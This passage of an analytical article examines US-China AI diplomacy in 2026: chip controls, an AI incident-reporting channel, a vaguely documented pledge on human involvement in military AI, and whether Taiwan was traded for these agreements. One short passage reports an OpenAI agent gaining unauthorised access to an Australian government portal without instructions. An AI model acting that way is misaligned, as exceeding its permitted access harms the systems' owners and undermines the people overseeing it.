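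The Council on Foreign Relations has reported that Chinese regulators are also considering banning the use of foreign foundries. Chinese designers can still have some less powerful chips made abroad, and a ban would send that work to SMIC and other domestic factories. The chips would probably be worse and more expensive at first, but as orders moved to Chinese factories, Washington would have less leverage from threatening to cut off foreign production.

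Chinese commentators describe all this as a response to pressure. According to Asia Times (2026), their consensus in July was that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. This view suits people who want the curbs lifted, but it fits China's treatment of the H200, where Beijing carried on replacing American chips when Washington relaxed a control.

### What the two governments wrote down about AI

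Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman did not announce an agenda.

Specialists in both countries were cautiously positive. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *Forum*, published at Stanford, wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

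Each side suspected that talk of AI danger was a trick to help the other. Chinese commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing. In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to benefit China, and Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" that would benefit the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments still agreed on a text later that month, which was easier because the text did not require anyone to slow down.

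Economic officials prepared the agreement in New York, where they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Both governments published statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes side by side. The statements agree on a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and on a communication channel for AI incidents.

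The statements differ slightly in timing and terminology. The American one gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", and the Chinese one as "in November 2026". The American statement also calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The American term therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two countries have opened talks specifically about machines far more capable than people.

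The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it is a useful warning. The White House described something as agreed that does not appear in the Chinese text. Several later claims about AI rest on American officials alone:

| Commitment | American source | Chinese source | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI | White House statement, September | Government statement, September | Whether the two sides meet |
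| Channel for AI incidents | White House statement, September | Government statement, September | Very little, unless a government reveals an alert |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, November 10 | Not in the Shenzhen readout | Whether shared methods appear |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent's television interview, November 20 | Shenzhen readout has only a general line on human control of AI | Almost nothing |

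### How the incident channel might work

People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline works because both sides know what a missile launch is, but Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which AI incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

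In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, China's security services might have mistaken the intrusion for an American cyberattack. A quick message explaining that a commercial AI system had acted without instructions could have prevented retaliation, if China believed it.

China would have some reason to doubt such a warning. A government that had ordered the intrusion would send the same message, so alerts sent through the channel would need supporting evidence, such as logs of what the system had done. The American government would also have to learn about the incident from the company first. It might then hesitate to tell a rival that an American model had escaped control, because the warning would reveal what the model could do.

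The channel could still be worth having, because it costs almost nothing and each government has an interest in receiving warnings, even if it is reluctant to send them. It would be most useful for accidents that the other side would notice anyway, since there would be little left to hide.

### Human involvement in military decisions

The boldest AI commitment is the least well documented. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's report contains no Chinese confirmation.

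The official Chinese account does not mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This could refer to what Bessent described, or it could be a general remark about AI safety. After the 2024 Lima summit, by contrast, both governments published the same words about human control of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out on November 28 that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

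Bessent's two phrases would also lead to very different rules. A rule that people must be involved in any military decision would bar a drone from deciding on its own to fire on a small boat, while a rule covering only major military action probably would not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a person approves each target, launches a weapon that picks its own targets, or only wrote the instructions months earlier.

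The vagueness matters most near Taiwan, where the two armed forces are most likely to meet. In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, the American president had authorised the AI weapon that misfired there. Because a human was involved, the agreement as Bessent described it would not have prevented the accident.

The agreement would also be hard to verify. An inspector could not tell from the outside whether a drone waited for a person's approval, and a later software update could change whether it did. Governments may keep such a promise because they distrust the technology themselves, but then the promise does little to change their behavior.

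This contrasts oddly with the administration's treatment of Anthropic, which it had punished nine months earlier for refusing to let Claude run lethal autonomous weapons. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the Pentagon had objected to a supplier setting the limit, and a limit on major operations would still allow many autonomous weapons. Still, Anthropic's contract terms were stricter than anything Washington has announced with Beijing.

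In September, the two governments also said they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This less noticed agreement may do more to prevent a clash than the AI channel. If an autonomous weapon misfired near Taiwan, commanders would need to reach each other within minutes, and a channel run by civilian officials would probably be too slow. However, the Chinese statement gave few details, and China has suspended military channels over Taiwan before.

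### Whether the dialogue has met

Under Trump, US and Chinese teams discussed AI face to face alongside trade talks before the Washington summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Both September statements refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the two governments count those talks as the first.

It is less clear whether a second round has taken place. Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. On November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate expert session. They may have held one quietly, or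 may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

A missed month would matter little in itself, but the second round of the Geneva talks never happened. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts at the September summit as a whole suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A fixed schedule and named officials would be the first evidence of such an effort on AI.

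### Taiwan at the summits

Xi raised Taiwan throughout the year. In Beijing in May he warned Trump of conflict if the United States mishandled it. In Shenzhen he told Trump to "do the right thing" and avoid what Xinhua translated as "major disruptions" to relations. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) translates the phrase as "great turbulence", which sounds more threatening, but neither version mentions AI.

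The White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the May summit, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*, although the subject had reportedly featured prominently in private. Its September fact sheet also omitted Taiwan, while China's foreign ministry mentioned the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

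The fact sheet's omission of Taiwan may mean that Trump made no concessions on it, since fact sheets mostly list deals. It may also mean that he did not want to annoy Xi by repeating American commitments. Either way, the omission does not change policy, because the Taiwan Relations Act remains in force.

Hours before Xinhua published its account of the Shenzhen meeting, Taiwan's government said the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India. The government has good reason to reassure its public, but Trump's wording gives its claim some support. Even in Xinhua's account, he kept to "does not support" when discussing independence and did not say "opposes".

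American behaviour did change on arms sales. In December 2025, nine days after Trump approved H200 chip sales to China, his administration announced about $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan, the largest package ever. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held large exercises around the island, but it went ahead with the 2026 summits.

A second arms package then stalled. Reports of its value ranged from about $14 billion to about $20 billion, perhaps because they counted different weapons. In a February 2026 phone call, Xi told Trump to handle arms sales prudently, and Trump said later that month that he was discussing them with Xi. Those discussions come close to abandoning Reagan's 1982 assurance about not consulting Beijing, even if Trump eventually approves the whole package.

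The delay may have causes besides China's objections. The opposition majority in Taiwan's legislature spent months holding up a special defence budget that President Lai wanted for weapons. The war with Iran may also have used up missiles that Taiwan hoped to buy.

### Was Taiwan traded for progress on AI or chips?

If Trump had traded Taiwan for something, an American concession on the island should line up with a Chinese concession on AI, or with movement on chips. The main events of the year before December 2026 line up poorly:

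| | Chips | AI safety | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | US approves H200 sales | No official talks | US announces record arms package |
| May 2026 | No agreement on export controls announced | Agreement to hold talks | Xi warns of conflict; second arms package on hold |
| September 2026 | Rivalry unresolved | Incident channel agreed | White House omits Taiwan from its statement |
| November 2026 | US tightens limits | Bessent reports military AI agreement | US "does not support" independence; Xi warns again |

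There is no sign that the United States and China traded concessions on chips for concessions on Taiwan. In December 2025, China got better chips and Taiwan got weapons. In November 2026, the United States tightened its chip limits while the second arms package for Taiwan was on hold, so any restraint China may have offered did not get it more chips.

The case that the United States delayed arms sales to Taiwan in exchange for AI talks is a little better, because the delay and the agreements came in the same year. But China took part in AI diplomacy in 2024 while the United States was still arming Taiwan, which showed that it did not need such a concession. The talks and telephone line that China agreed to in 2026 were also small commitments, so it did not need to ask for much in return.

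A looser connection between the arms sale and the AI talks is more plausible. Trump wanted Chinese purchases of farm goods and steady supplies of rare earths, and a large arms sale could have wrecked the summits where he hoped to get them. Those summits also produced the AI agreements, so holding back the weapons may have helped the AI talks without either president offering one for the other. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, such as agriculture, to build trust for harder subjects like AI and chips. On that view, cooperation on AI safety depends on the general state of relations, which Taiwan could upset at any time.

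ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan and technology competition among the questions that the September meeting left unresolved. That fits a loose connection between the two issues better than a secret bargain, which would have settled at least one of them. It would also fit if the issues were not connected at all. The events of 2026 don't show whether there was a loose connection or none, because the United States made no large new arms sale to Taiwan while the AI talks were under way.

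Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club near Miami. They have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If Trump approves the second arms package for Taiwan after that, China's decision to keep or suspend the incident channel will show whether the AI talks have become more independent of Taiwan than the military talks were in 2022 and the nuclear talks were in 2024.
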